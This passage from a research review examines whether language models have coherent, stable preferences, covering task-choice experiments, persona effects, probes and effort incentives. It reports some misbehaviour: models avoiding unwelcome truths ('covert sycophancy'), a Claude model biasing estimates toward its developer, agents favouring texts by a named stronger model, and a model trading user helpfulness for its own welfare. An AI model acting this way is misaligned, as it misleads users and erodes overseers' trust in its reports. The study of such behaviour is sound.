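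Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0045 and recovered 0.00456 from its choices on new pairs. The training included examples in which position made no difference, and the model's score for treating identical portfolios alike rose from 0.836 to 0.987. Developers can therefore train a coherent utility function into a model, at least for a simple choice like this one.

### One ranking or several

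All the fits so far assume one scale per model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Chawla, Thompson and Young, tests that assumption with seven open models and four questions about sets of 50 items: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

If every item has one utility and the same kind of noise affects them all, choices must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if x beats y 80% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time, x must beat z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations than sampling noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and question, even when they held the wording and order fixed. In one case, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and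 the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of coherent rankings, their proposed explanation, can produce such a cycle. Suppose one third of a model's answers follow each of these:

- metaphors, conversions, limericks
- conversions, limericks, metaphors
- limericks, metaphors, conversions

The model then chooses metaphors over conversions, conversions over limericks, and limericks over metaphors, each two times in three. These totals form a cycle even though each answer comes from a consistent ranking. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described the same paradox in voting.

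To estimate such mixtures, Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))]

Ranking k applies with probability πₖ and has its own scores θ. The term αₖ is the probability that the model in effect picks between the two options at random. The team fitted this mixture to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest, repeating until each pair had been held out once. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

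The evidence against a single ranking with uniform noise is strong. But Mazeika and colleagues' version of Thurstone's model allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, and unequal noise alone can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose metaphors and limericks have mean utilities of 0.3 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a vaguely described "research task" has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 3. Metaphors beat limericks 98% of the time and limericks beat the research task 51% of the time, but metaphors beat the research task only 55% of the time, even though the means rank all three consistently. Unequal noise can't explain a true cycle like the one with the athlete, though, because this model can't produce one.

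Several rankings don't explain all the violations of transitivity either. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, a single ranking fit best, yet the model's choices still violated transitivity more than chance would allow. The method was also less reliable on simulated data with five rankings, so the highest estimates are uncertain, such as 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the same dilemmas.

A second ranking may reflect confusion rather than a second set of values. It took about three rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, a question with a correct answer. Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, came third in two of them and forty-first in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. On moral questions they interpret the rankings as competing values, but the statistics alone can't distinguish competing values from confusion.

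Each conversation yields only one choice, so the investigator can't see which ranking produced it and has to infer the mixture of rankings from choices across many pairs. Asking about several pairs in the same conversation would show more directly whether the answers fit a single ranking, but it would also let earlier answers influence later ones.

### What a coherent scale leaves open

A coherent scale adds to the case for a preference because it predicts choices not yet observed. Suppose the investigator fits utilities to 53 of the 66 pairs of tasks, and those utilities correctly predict which task the model chooses in 12 of the remaining 13. Guessing would do at least as well less than 0.2% of the time. It is then implausible that the model has an unrelated habit for each pair or makes up a new answer to every question.

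But any rule that puts the tasks in order will pass the same test. A model that always names the task with the shorter description never produces a cycle, and its held-out accuracy is 100%. A model that reports facts also passes. Qwen 3.6 35B compared city populations with almost no violations of transitivity, but that doesn't show that it prefers large cities.

The same problem affects questions that do ask for a preference. A model might rank outcomes by how good most people would consider them, or tasks by how useful they seem. Either ranking could be coherent, respond correctly to a ladder and extend to new cases. Whether it is the model's own preference depends on whether it also governs what the model does when no one has asked it to judge.

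Some of these alternatives are easy to test. The investigator can rewrite the twelve task descriptions, making the short ones long and the long ones short, then ask about all the pairs again and refit the scale. If the metaphors keep their place, description length did not put them there. The investigator can also ask, in separate conversations, which task in each pair is more useful to the user, and fit a second scale to those answers. The investigator can then examine the pairs on which the two scales disagree, because preferring a task and considering it more useful predict different choices only for those pairs.

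## Making the model act on its choice

To find out whether a ranking is more than a judgement, the investigator has to look at what the model does. The table lists four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example with the two tasks | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated ranking | The model writes that it likes metaphors more than conversions | It repeats what assistants usually say |
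| A choice in a hypothetical story | Answering as an office worker with a free hour, the model picks the metaphors | It predicts what the office worker would do |
| A choice that the model must carry out | The model names the metaphors and then writes them | It picks by habit, or picks the task it does better |
| An effect on behaviour where nobody asked for a choice | Given both tasks in one job, the model leaves the conversions unfinished | The conversions are harder to finish |

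### Choices in hypothetical stories

Some studies use the term "revealed preference" for choices in stories. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked commercial models 23 general questions and then raised the same issues in short scenarios. One question was whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model played Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000 a year. It had to say whether it liked Veronica, who looks average and earns $90,000, or Flora, who is very attractive and earns $70,000.

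They measured the difference between the two kinds of answer as

D = |P(principle | scenario) − P(principle)|

If 90% of a model's general answers put looks first but it picks Flora in only 53% of the scenarios, D is 0.37. GPT-4.1 also averaged 0.37 across all the questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.36.

Like the dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues used, these choices are hypothetical, and nothing the model does next depends on the answer. The paired questions also differ in content. A model can hold without contradiction that most people put looks first and that Peter would like Veronica. Similarly, someone may accept sacrificing one life to save five but refuse to steer a car into two people to save five. The average of 0.37 shows that the answers depend on context, but not that the models act against their stated principles.

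### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues required 20 models from ten providers to carry out their choices. Each model wrote A or B on the first line of its reply and then did the chosen task in the same reply.

Their test of tedium included both metaphors and temperature conversions, but the models never chose between the two. Each trial offered two lists of the same task, one twice as long as the other, such as 20 or 40 temperatures. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (metaphors, crossword clues and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 150 choices per task.

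A metaphor takes more text than a converted temperature, so a simple dislike of long outputs would affect the two tasks differently. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for each task:

P(shorter list) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + b log₂ T)])

Here T is the average number of tokens that the shorter list requires. They averaged each curve over the same range of T and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model takes the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 45% of the time for creative tasks of the same length, the gap is 35 percentage points.

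Models usually chose the shorter list more often when the task was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models avoided long tedious lists and sought out long creative ones.

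Saving tokens can't explain this, because the comparison holds length fixed, but avoiding errors might. Any of the 160 conversions in a list could be wrong, while a metaphor can hardly be wrong, and a model trained on checkable answers may have learned to keep such lists short. A tedious task without wrong answers, such as listing arbitrary three-digit numbers, would show whether the model is avoiding errors or tedium.

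The experiment also doesn't show that a model would rather write metaphors than convert temperatures. A model may prefer one task to another even if it wants to do only a little of it.

### Questions built from the models' own writing

Wang and colleagues also had each model choose which of two questions to answer. They took 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 that they called "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write freely, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that could have led to each text. For example, it turned an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi into a casual question about what makes fungi so special.

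Nearly all of the 20 models favoured leisure questions over every other category. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, and requests for recommendations and ethical judgements scored badly with all 20.

The free writing was very uniform. Each model wrote 20 essays from a prompt that left topic, format and style completely open. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative" and only 19 "whimsical", the next most common label. Memory was the most frequent subject, followed by attention.

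On their own, these essays look more like a default than a preference, because the prompt leaves everything open and post-training tends to narrow the range of answers to open prompts. The model's choice of leisure questions adds evidence of a preference, since the model passes over a real alternative each time. But both results could have the same cause, because the model might choose a question simply because it leads to the kind of text the model most readily produces.

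Another difference is that a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest. Wang and colleagues imitated the casual grammar and capitalisation of real users to reduce this problem. A stronger control would build questions in the same way from essays that models wrote on assigned subjects.

The uniformity largely disappeared when the models had tools. In these sessions the prompt did mention "free time", and the models had a terminal, web access and up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The contemplative mood therefore seems specific to open-ended writing.

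### Avoiding unwelcome truths

Wang and colleagues also analysed 514 questions, which the models had labelled for 15 features. The largest effects included the following, converted here from Elo points into the chance that a question beats one that is otherwise alike but has the lowest level of the feature.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
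| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| High potential to help | +204 | 76% |

Wang and colleagues call avoiding unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". They say training on human approval used to make models flatter users, and now makes them avoid saying anything unflattering.

The avoidance appears in all 20 models, so it is probably real, but its cause is less certain. Questions with unwelcome answers may also be questions that a short text can't answer responsibly, and the analysis controls only for the 14 other features. A model that passes over such a question when another is available also might not evade it when it is the only one. Comparing how honestly models answer questions with and without unwelcome answers would show whether the avoidance continues when they have to reply.

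### Cycles and position

More capable models were less likely to make cyclic choices, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Position bias explains part of this. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so a model that always took the first one would seem to choose between the questions at random, and random choices produce cycles.

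Leaving out the six models that would choose the question in one position at least 76% of the time when both questions were equally attractive weakened the correlation to −0.60. The rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. Without the seven most position-biased models, the same analysis on 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work, gave a correlation of only −0.25, which is compatible with no relationship.

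Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for predicting how the models will behave. But the cause matters when the question is whether models have preferences about tasks, and the GDPval results are then weak evidence that coherence grows with capability.

### Whether doing the task creates real stakes

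Wang and colleagues argue that the models' choices "have real consequences for them, and they know this". They compare their design to economics experiments in which participants receive what they choose. A participant who values one option at 5 and another at 3 loses 2 by choosing the worse one, and so has a reason to report their preference truthfully. But a participant who values both at 4 loses nothing either way and may take the first.

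Likewise, having to do the task gives a model a reason to choose truthfully only if it already cares which task it does, which is what the experiment is supposed to establish. The requirement is still useful because it connects the choice to what the model does next, and so excludes a model that names the conversions and then writes metaphors.

In the GDPval experiment, the consequence was less real. The researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens, which matters little because the models couldn't know this when they chose. But the researchers also wrote in the prompt that any reference files would arrive "at the time of completion", and then told the model to begin work without them, so a model could reasonably infer that it would not have to finish.

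*Social Priors* (2026) adapts the design to 60 creative and tedious tasks, and varies who benefits from the work. It infers the choice from the probabilities of the first token, before the model starts the task. The prompt says the choice will have a consequence, but the measurement doesn't depend on whether it does. The study also adds a useful option to opt out, with a utility fixed at zero. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a pair of tasks with utilities of 3 and 1 produces the same 88–12 split as a pair with utilities of −1 and −3. Only the opt-out option shows that the model would rather do neither task in the second pair.

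The most direct test of whether the requirement matters is to present the same pairs with and without it. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides related evidence. Models rated their motivation for single tasks and, in separate sessions, chose one of two tasks to carry out. The bigger the difference in ratings, the more likely they were to choose the higher-rated task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average.

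That is good evidence that the ratings and the choices have a common source. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well the model will do on it. An investigator could rule this out by comparing tasks on which the model is equally accurate.

### The missing base models

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, developers reward models for doing tedious work and have no obvious reason to train an aversion to real estate. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a preference may be an unintended side effect of training. Human writing is full of complaints about tedium, so a base model might already be slightly averse to it, and a small KL weight could then turn that into a strong aversion.

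Comparing the models with their base versions would help, but Wang and colleagues say they had no access to these. That is true of the commercial models, but West and Potts had already tested a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 20 models, in their study of random numbers. Although a base model may not follow an instruction to choose and then work, an investigator could still give it a few worked examples and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two letters.

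### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models and reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes with new releases. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* explains that, for the Claude 4 card, Anthropic converted choices between pairs of tasks into Elo ratings, with the option of doing nothing set at zero. Later cards, including the one for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), also have a section on task preferences.

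For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used 3,600 synthetic tasks. According to the summary *Task Preferences*, the strongest predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Its choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. Mythos Preview was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work that it could explore on its own.

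These findings suggest another explanation for the 90 metaphors. Converting ten temperatures is easy, so a model that favours difficult tasks would choose the metaphors even if it had no preference for creative work. Offering a conversion problem harder than the metaphors would test this.

The preferences also change from one model to the next. According to Anthropic's summary in the June 2026 card, Claude Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. It was also somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness to the user before its own circumstances. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, whose card came out the same month, was more willing to give up some helpfulness in return for changes to its own welfare. Sonnet 5 also showed no aversion to tasks in a cold or contemptuous tone.

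A difference between cards can reflect a change in how models take tests as well as a change in their preferences. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this objection to the model's welfare results in *Claude Opus 5*. He thinks the model seems better than earlier ones at giving the right answers to test questions. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

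### Promising a preferred outcome

If a model prefers an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when good work would bring that outcome about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this with the seven models whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The outcomes included saving people in a given country, saving animals and enacting a policy.

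The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Zhou and Ackerman promised each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether other changes to the prompt affected quality.

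| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort, against no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

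Promising a preferred outcome had no clear effect on any of the four tasks or in any of the seven models. The interval ends at 53.6%, so any average effect is also far smaller than the effect of simply asking the model to try harder.

Three further checks make the result more convincing. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't produce a larger difference in quality. The models did no better when they could reason before writing essays. And the request for effort had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to improve, but preferred outcomes did not beat it.

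*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's own account of the work, reports one small exception, a positive effect at the largest utility gaps that came entirely from policies. The effect seems to have arisen because the models wrote worse texts for policies they ranked very low, rather than better texts for policies they liked.

### Donation advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results. They measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then tested whether these preferences affected the models' behavior in separate conversations.

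The models' advice followed their rankings closely. Its correlation with the original ranking was between 0.94 and 0.98 when a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, and between 0.80 and 0.91 when the user had $100,000 to divide. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking which one to give to.

The refusals are more informative, since nobody asked the models to treat the recipients differently. All five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Still, a preference may not be the cause. Three models cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of their refusals about the least preferred recipients, compared with 1% to 2% for the most preferred. Perhaps the low-ranked recipients were more controversial, and training had taught the models both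 to rank controversial recipients low and to avoid giving advice about them.

Slama and colleagues tested whether models' preferences affected their performance by telling them that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, and one showed some sign of the opposite. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers in 9,427.

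They found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, but those tests would have missed an effect as small as the one in the reading test. Each model attempted each of 16 hacking challenges 25 times for its five favourite recipients and 25 times for its five least favourite, which gives 400 attempts per group. At a success rate near 50%, that is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about ten percentage points or more, even if every attempt were independent. For the 53 general-assistant tasks, the threshold is about five points.

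Such tests may also leave little room for extra effort. Before choosing the writing tasks, Ackerman tried a strongly worded appeal for effort on standard science, mathematics and programming tests, and scores did not improve. If urging a model to try harder doesn't raise its score, a preferred charity probably won't either.

### Two readings of the null result

The first reading is that the models judge one outcome to be better without preferring it. A person can rank wines by reputation without wanting to drink any of them. This reading would explain why utilities predicted the models' choices so well but made no difference to their writing, however large the gap in utility. It also fits the finding that the models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with nothing at stake.

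On the other reading, the model has the preference, but it doesn't motivate the model in this setting. A translator may care more about one client's cause than another's and still translate both to the same standard. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness could make models work equally well for everyone in this way. The success of the appeal for effort doesn't rule this out, because the translator's usual standard needn't be the highest possible.

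The promise may also have been too weak. If the model acts on expected value, its incentive to write better for the preferred outcome is

q × Δp × (U₁ − U₂)

where q is the probability it assigns to the funding being real, Δp is how much extra care would raise its chance of winning, and U₁ and U₂ are the two utilities. With q at 0.2 and Δp at 0.1, only 2% of the utility gap remains.

The models may not have believed the scenario was real. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes changed their writing in the same kind of prompt, and that their written reasoning rarely questioned the scenario. The reply is fair but not decisive, because training might make a model cautious about any mention of bioweapons, whether or not it believes the scenario.

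Other experiments show that a model's values can affect its work even when no one asks it to choose. In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and it gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. Coding agents gave higher marks to texts labelled with the name of a more capable model, although the same model had written all of them.

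The most useful comparison is the experiment in which the model's estimates of giraffe spots shifted toward a good cause. The model's answer determined where the money went, so Δp was 1, whereas a better essay only improved the odds. The giraffe experiment also set a good cause against a bad one, rather than two outcomes from the model's own ranking. Either difference could explain why values had an effect in that experiment but not in the essay experiment.

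An investigator could test this by using the fitted utilities to set the stakes in the giraffe question. An estimate above the threshold would fund an outcome from the top of the model's ranking, and one below it would fund an outcome from the bottom. If the estimates favored the higher-ranked outcome, the preference would affect the model's answers when they decide the result. If they didn't, the first reading would become much more likely.

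A model's actions can also misrepresent its preferences. For example, a player that looks only one round ahead may exhaust a resource that it would rather preserve. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) examines models playing three games in which individual and shared interests conflict, such as managing a common resource. Its statistical model estimates what a player values together with how well it plans, how often it repeats its last move and how often it chooses at random.

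Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. This suggests that behaviour can reveal something stable that direct questions miss, and that a poor match between a model's answers and actions doesn't by itself show that the model has no preference.

Zhou and Ackerman's result is strong evidence that models don't write better when the writing would lead to an outcome they rank higher. It is much weaker evidence about preferences between tasks, because they kept the task the same and varied only its outcome.

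### Testing the metaphors and the temperatures

For the original pair of tasks, the investigator can ask the model only to choose in some conversations, and to choose and then complete the whole task in others. Both versions should present the tasks in both orders and let the model decline. The two tasks should require about the same amount of text. If ten metaphors take 250 tokens and one conversion takes five, the ten metaphors should be compared with 50 conversions.

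The investigator can also look for effects when the model isn't asked to choose, by putting both lists into a single job and varying which comes first. A model that prefers metaphors might do them first even when they are listed second, shorten the list of conversions, or make more mistakes in it. The investigator needs to compare the error rate with the rate for the same conversions on their own, since the model may simply be worse at conversions.

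The investigator should also include a version of the prompt that asks for special care. If that doesn't change the quality of the work, the measure is too insensitive for a null result to mean anything. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 75% takes about 30 decided comparisons from the judges, while 55% takes about 800 and 51.2% takes more than 13,000.

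## Whether the choice survives a change of persona or deployment

Even if the model passes every earlier check, its choice of the metaphors could depend on the helpful character it normally plays, or on the plain chat setting in which the investigator asked. The next check changes the character and the setting while keeping the two tasks the same.

### What the disposition belongs to

A disposition to choose metaphors could belong to the model's weights, the parameters that stay the same in every conversation after training. It could also belong to the Assistant, the character that Marks and colleagues describe, or to a deployment, which is the model plus its tools and system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives it before the user's first message).

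The table shows invented results for three models that all name the metaphors 90 times in 100 in plain chat.

| Setting | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, no system prompt | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System prompt for a hotel's help desk | 88% | 89% | 35% |
| Playing a lighthouse keeper | 87% | 45% | 40% |
| Playing a villain | 85% | 20% | 55% |
| What the preference seems to belong to | The weights | The Assistant | Plain chat only |

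An investigator who had only the first row could not tell these models apart.

Philosophers disagree about which of these things could have a preference. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, 100 new conversations involve 100 quasi-agents, of which 90 chose the metaphors and ten chose the temperatures. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) also take seriously the view that a mind is the machinery in the model that contributes to its behaviour when it plays a given character. On that view, all 100 answers would come from one mind.

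The investigator doesn't have to settle what holds the preference, but "the model prefers metaphors" is ambiguous until they say what "the model" refers to. A claim about the weights is the hardest to support. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rules out the model itself partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts.

### Rankings and trade-offs in five settings

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* measured how much the deployment affects a model's choices. It gave five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in five settings. In one, the prompt contained only the question. In the others, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose an option to complete it. None of the prompts told the model to adopt a persona. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The study collected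 more than 1.2 million choices.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers then compared each pair of settings for each model and trait. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when the researchers only paraphrased the question and 5% when they only changed the temperature. At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of comparisons would differ by chance, so temperature had no clear effect.

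Only some of this is evidence about preferences. The choices also differed in 31% of comparisons for the two factual traits, life expectancy and democracy, compared with 40% for the four subjective ones. The facts are the same in every setting, so the setting must also affect how models recall or weigh them. Still, the subjective rankings changed more. The average gap in rank between richer "Global North" countries and the rest varied by 1.9 places between settings for subjective traits and by 0.4 for factual ones.

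The second experiment fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money and preventing an AI's shutdown. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But this figure includes many easy comparisons, such as between a saved life and a debt. Among outcomes about human life, the average correlation was 0.88, and it was 0.71 between the two settings that disagreed most. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings.

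Trade-offs changed more. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other, which gave five ratios. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. When it wrote school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other settings.

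The factor of 2.47 probably overstates the effect of the setting. The largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the setting had no effect. The ratio is also unstable when an outcome is barely better than no change, which has a utility of zero on this scale. If the estimate for such an outcome rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratio halves.

The study also doesn't establish why the choices changed. A model writing a video script may choose the country that the presenter would probably praise, while its own ranking stays the same. The plain question also suggests a certain kind of reader and answer, so it doesn't reveal a purer preference. Its results were among the least typical of the five.

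The size of the effect seems to depend on the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested how often 30 models chose long-term over short-term benefits in eight scenarios, such as deciding as the head of a household. The rate shifted by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely changed for others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the scenario and Llama-3.1-8B the least.

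### Languages and long conversations

A model can answer differently when asked in another language than when asked to play a native speaker of that language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared these two methods on 600 questions about interpersonal problems, using eight models and an identical final question about what to do. The models chose confrontation significantly more often when they played native speakers than when they generated their answers in the language itself. An investigator testing whether a preference holds in Spanish therefore has to ask in Spanish rather than ask the model to play a Spanish speaker.

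Long conversations can change answers too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' choices of tools changed in line with their stated beliefs. Such a shift is not necessarily a fault, since the texts may have contained good arguments. To measure the effect of length alone, the investigator needs a conversation of the same length that gives no reason to favour either option.

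The topic of the conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates the Assistant from other characters. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. This is a problem for the test, because the question about metaphors and temperatures is itself the latest message, and such a practical request may move the model back toward the Assistant.

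### What a probe can add

Choices alone don't show whether two characters use separate machinery or the same machinery with different results. Gilg and colleagues looked for the answer with a linear probe, a formula that predicts a quantity from a model's internal activity:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers representing the activity at the end of a task description, and w and b are fitted to the data. The utilities came from the model's choices between pairs of tasks. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. They remained accurate for topics the researchers had left out of the fitting. A probe fitted to a separate text-encoding model's output for the same tasks did worse, so the original probe probably used more than the subject matter.

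The researchers then gave Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an "evil" persona. The probe's predictions for the evil persona had a correlation of +0.24 with that persona's own utilities. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's utilities should have scored about −0.15, which is the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the evil persona's. The probe beat this kind of baseline in all 42 combinations of fitting on one persona and testing on another.

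Still, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. When the researchers fitted a probe to one non-Assistant persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the second persona's utilities but at 0.67 with the first's. The probe's predictions therefore still reflect much of what the first persona prefers.

Intervening on the model's activity gives stronger evidence that the personas share machinery. Gilg and colleagues used the pattern that had controlled the Assistant's choices in Gemma to control those of the six other characters, moving their chance of choosing a given task between about 5% and 95% on average. They could even make the evil persona choose harmless tasks. Its prompt called for the opposite choice, so this result counts against the suggestion that the pattern only makes the model obey its persona prompt.

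But characters can share the same machinery and still have different preferences. The results suggest that Gemma's weights contain a common way of marking an option as favoured, but that the character largely determines which options are marked. Gilg and colleagues also looked for one set of preferences underneath all the characters and found no clear sign of it.

The failure of the intervention in Qwen suggests that even the common mechanism may not be general. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen to be sadistic, instead of prompting it, the Assistant's probe did not predict its utilities (a correlation of −0.10). But in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did carry over to characters that others had created by training.

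The pattern might represent how much the current character favours a task, or how much approval the model expects for doing it. The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, although the researchers had fitted it only to task choices, and in Gemma this distinction reversed when the model played a compulsive liar. Either interpretation could explain that. The intervention doesn't show which is right, because a model that seeks approval would also choose a task whose expected approval had gone up.

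An investigator could test whether expected approval explains the choices by fitting a second probe to the model's judgements of which task a user would approve of more. If the first probe predicts the choices better where the two probes disagree, that explanation is less likely.

### Pretending and choosing differently

One might object that any agent can follow an instruction to act against its preferences. A vegetarian actor can order a steak on stage. So if a model stops choosing metaphors when it plays a mathematician, that doesn't show that the Assistant never preferred them.

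The objection holds for direct instructions. A prompt such as "choose the conversions" tests only whether the model obeys, and many persona prompts come close to this. Gilg and colleagues told their mathematician persona that creative writing feels like a waste of time, so it would hardly be surprising if it switched away from metaphors.

A model that adopts a persona may only be pretending, giving answers that suit the role while its other dispositions stay the same, or its choices may really have changed. A real change should extend to matters that the prompt doesn't mention. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Those representations changed more in models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Similarly,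 the ordinary Assistant still refuses harmful requests when it plays the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, while a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not.

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps a disposition when instructed to act against it. They used DPO to train four small models to favour either logic or personal values, then told them to do the opposite. In one task, the model chose between a machine with one recorded result and a machine with three.

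| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Chose the machine with one result, no instruction | Chose it when told to use logic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained to favour personal values | 31.3% | 66.3% |

The instruction reduced the gap between the two versions from 43 percentage points to 12, or from 1.85 to 0.62 in log-odds. Measured in log-odds, about a third of the trained disposition remained while the model followed an instruction against it.

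Across 138 comparisons, the effect of training kept its direction in 73.9% and reversed in 26.1%. This result is weaker than it sounds because Liu and colleagues counted an effect as retained if the instructed model still differed from the original, uninstructed model in the same direction. The instruction alone could produce that difference. Comparing both versions under the same instruction, as in the table, avoids this problem.

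For the metaphors, the investigator can use two mirrored roles, one a character who mildly dislikes creative writing and the other a character who mildly dislikes routine calculation. Suppose the model chooses the metaphors 30% of the time in the first role and 97% in the second. The log-odds are −0.85 and 3.48. If the two roles shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, the average, 1.31, is the model's own remaining lean, equivalent to choosing the metaphors 79% of the time. If the average were close to zero, the original 90% would look more like a default that either role can replace.

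The roles should be mild, because a model that obeys them completely will choose an option nearly 0% of the time in one role and nearly 100% in the other, which leaves nothing to measure. A model that ignores both roles doesn't necessarily have a strong preference, since one-sided training can also make a model less steerable.

### Reporting the range

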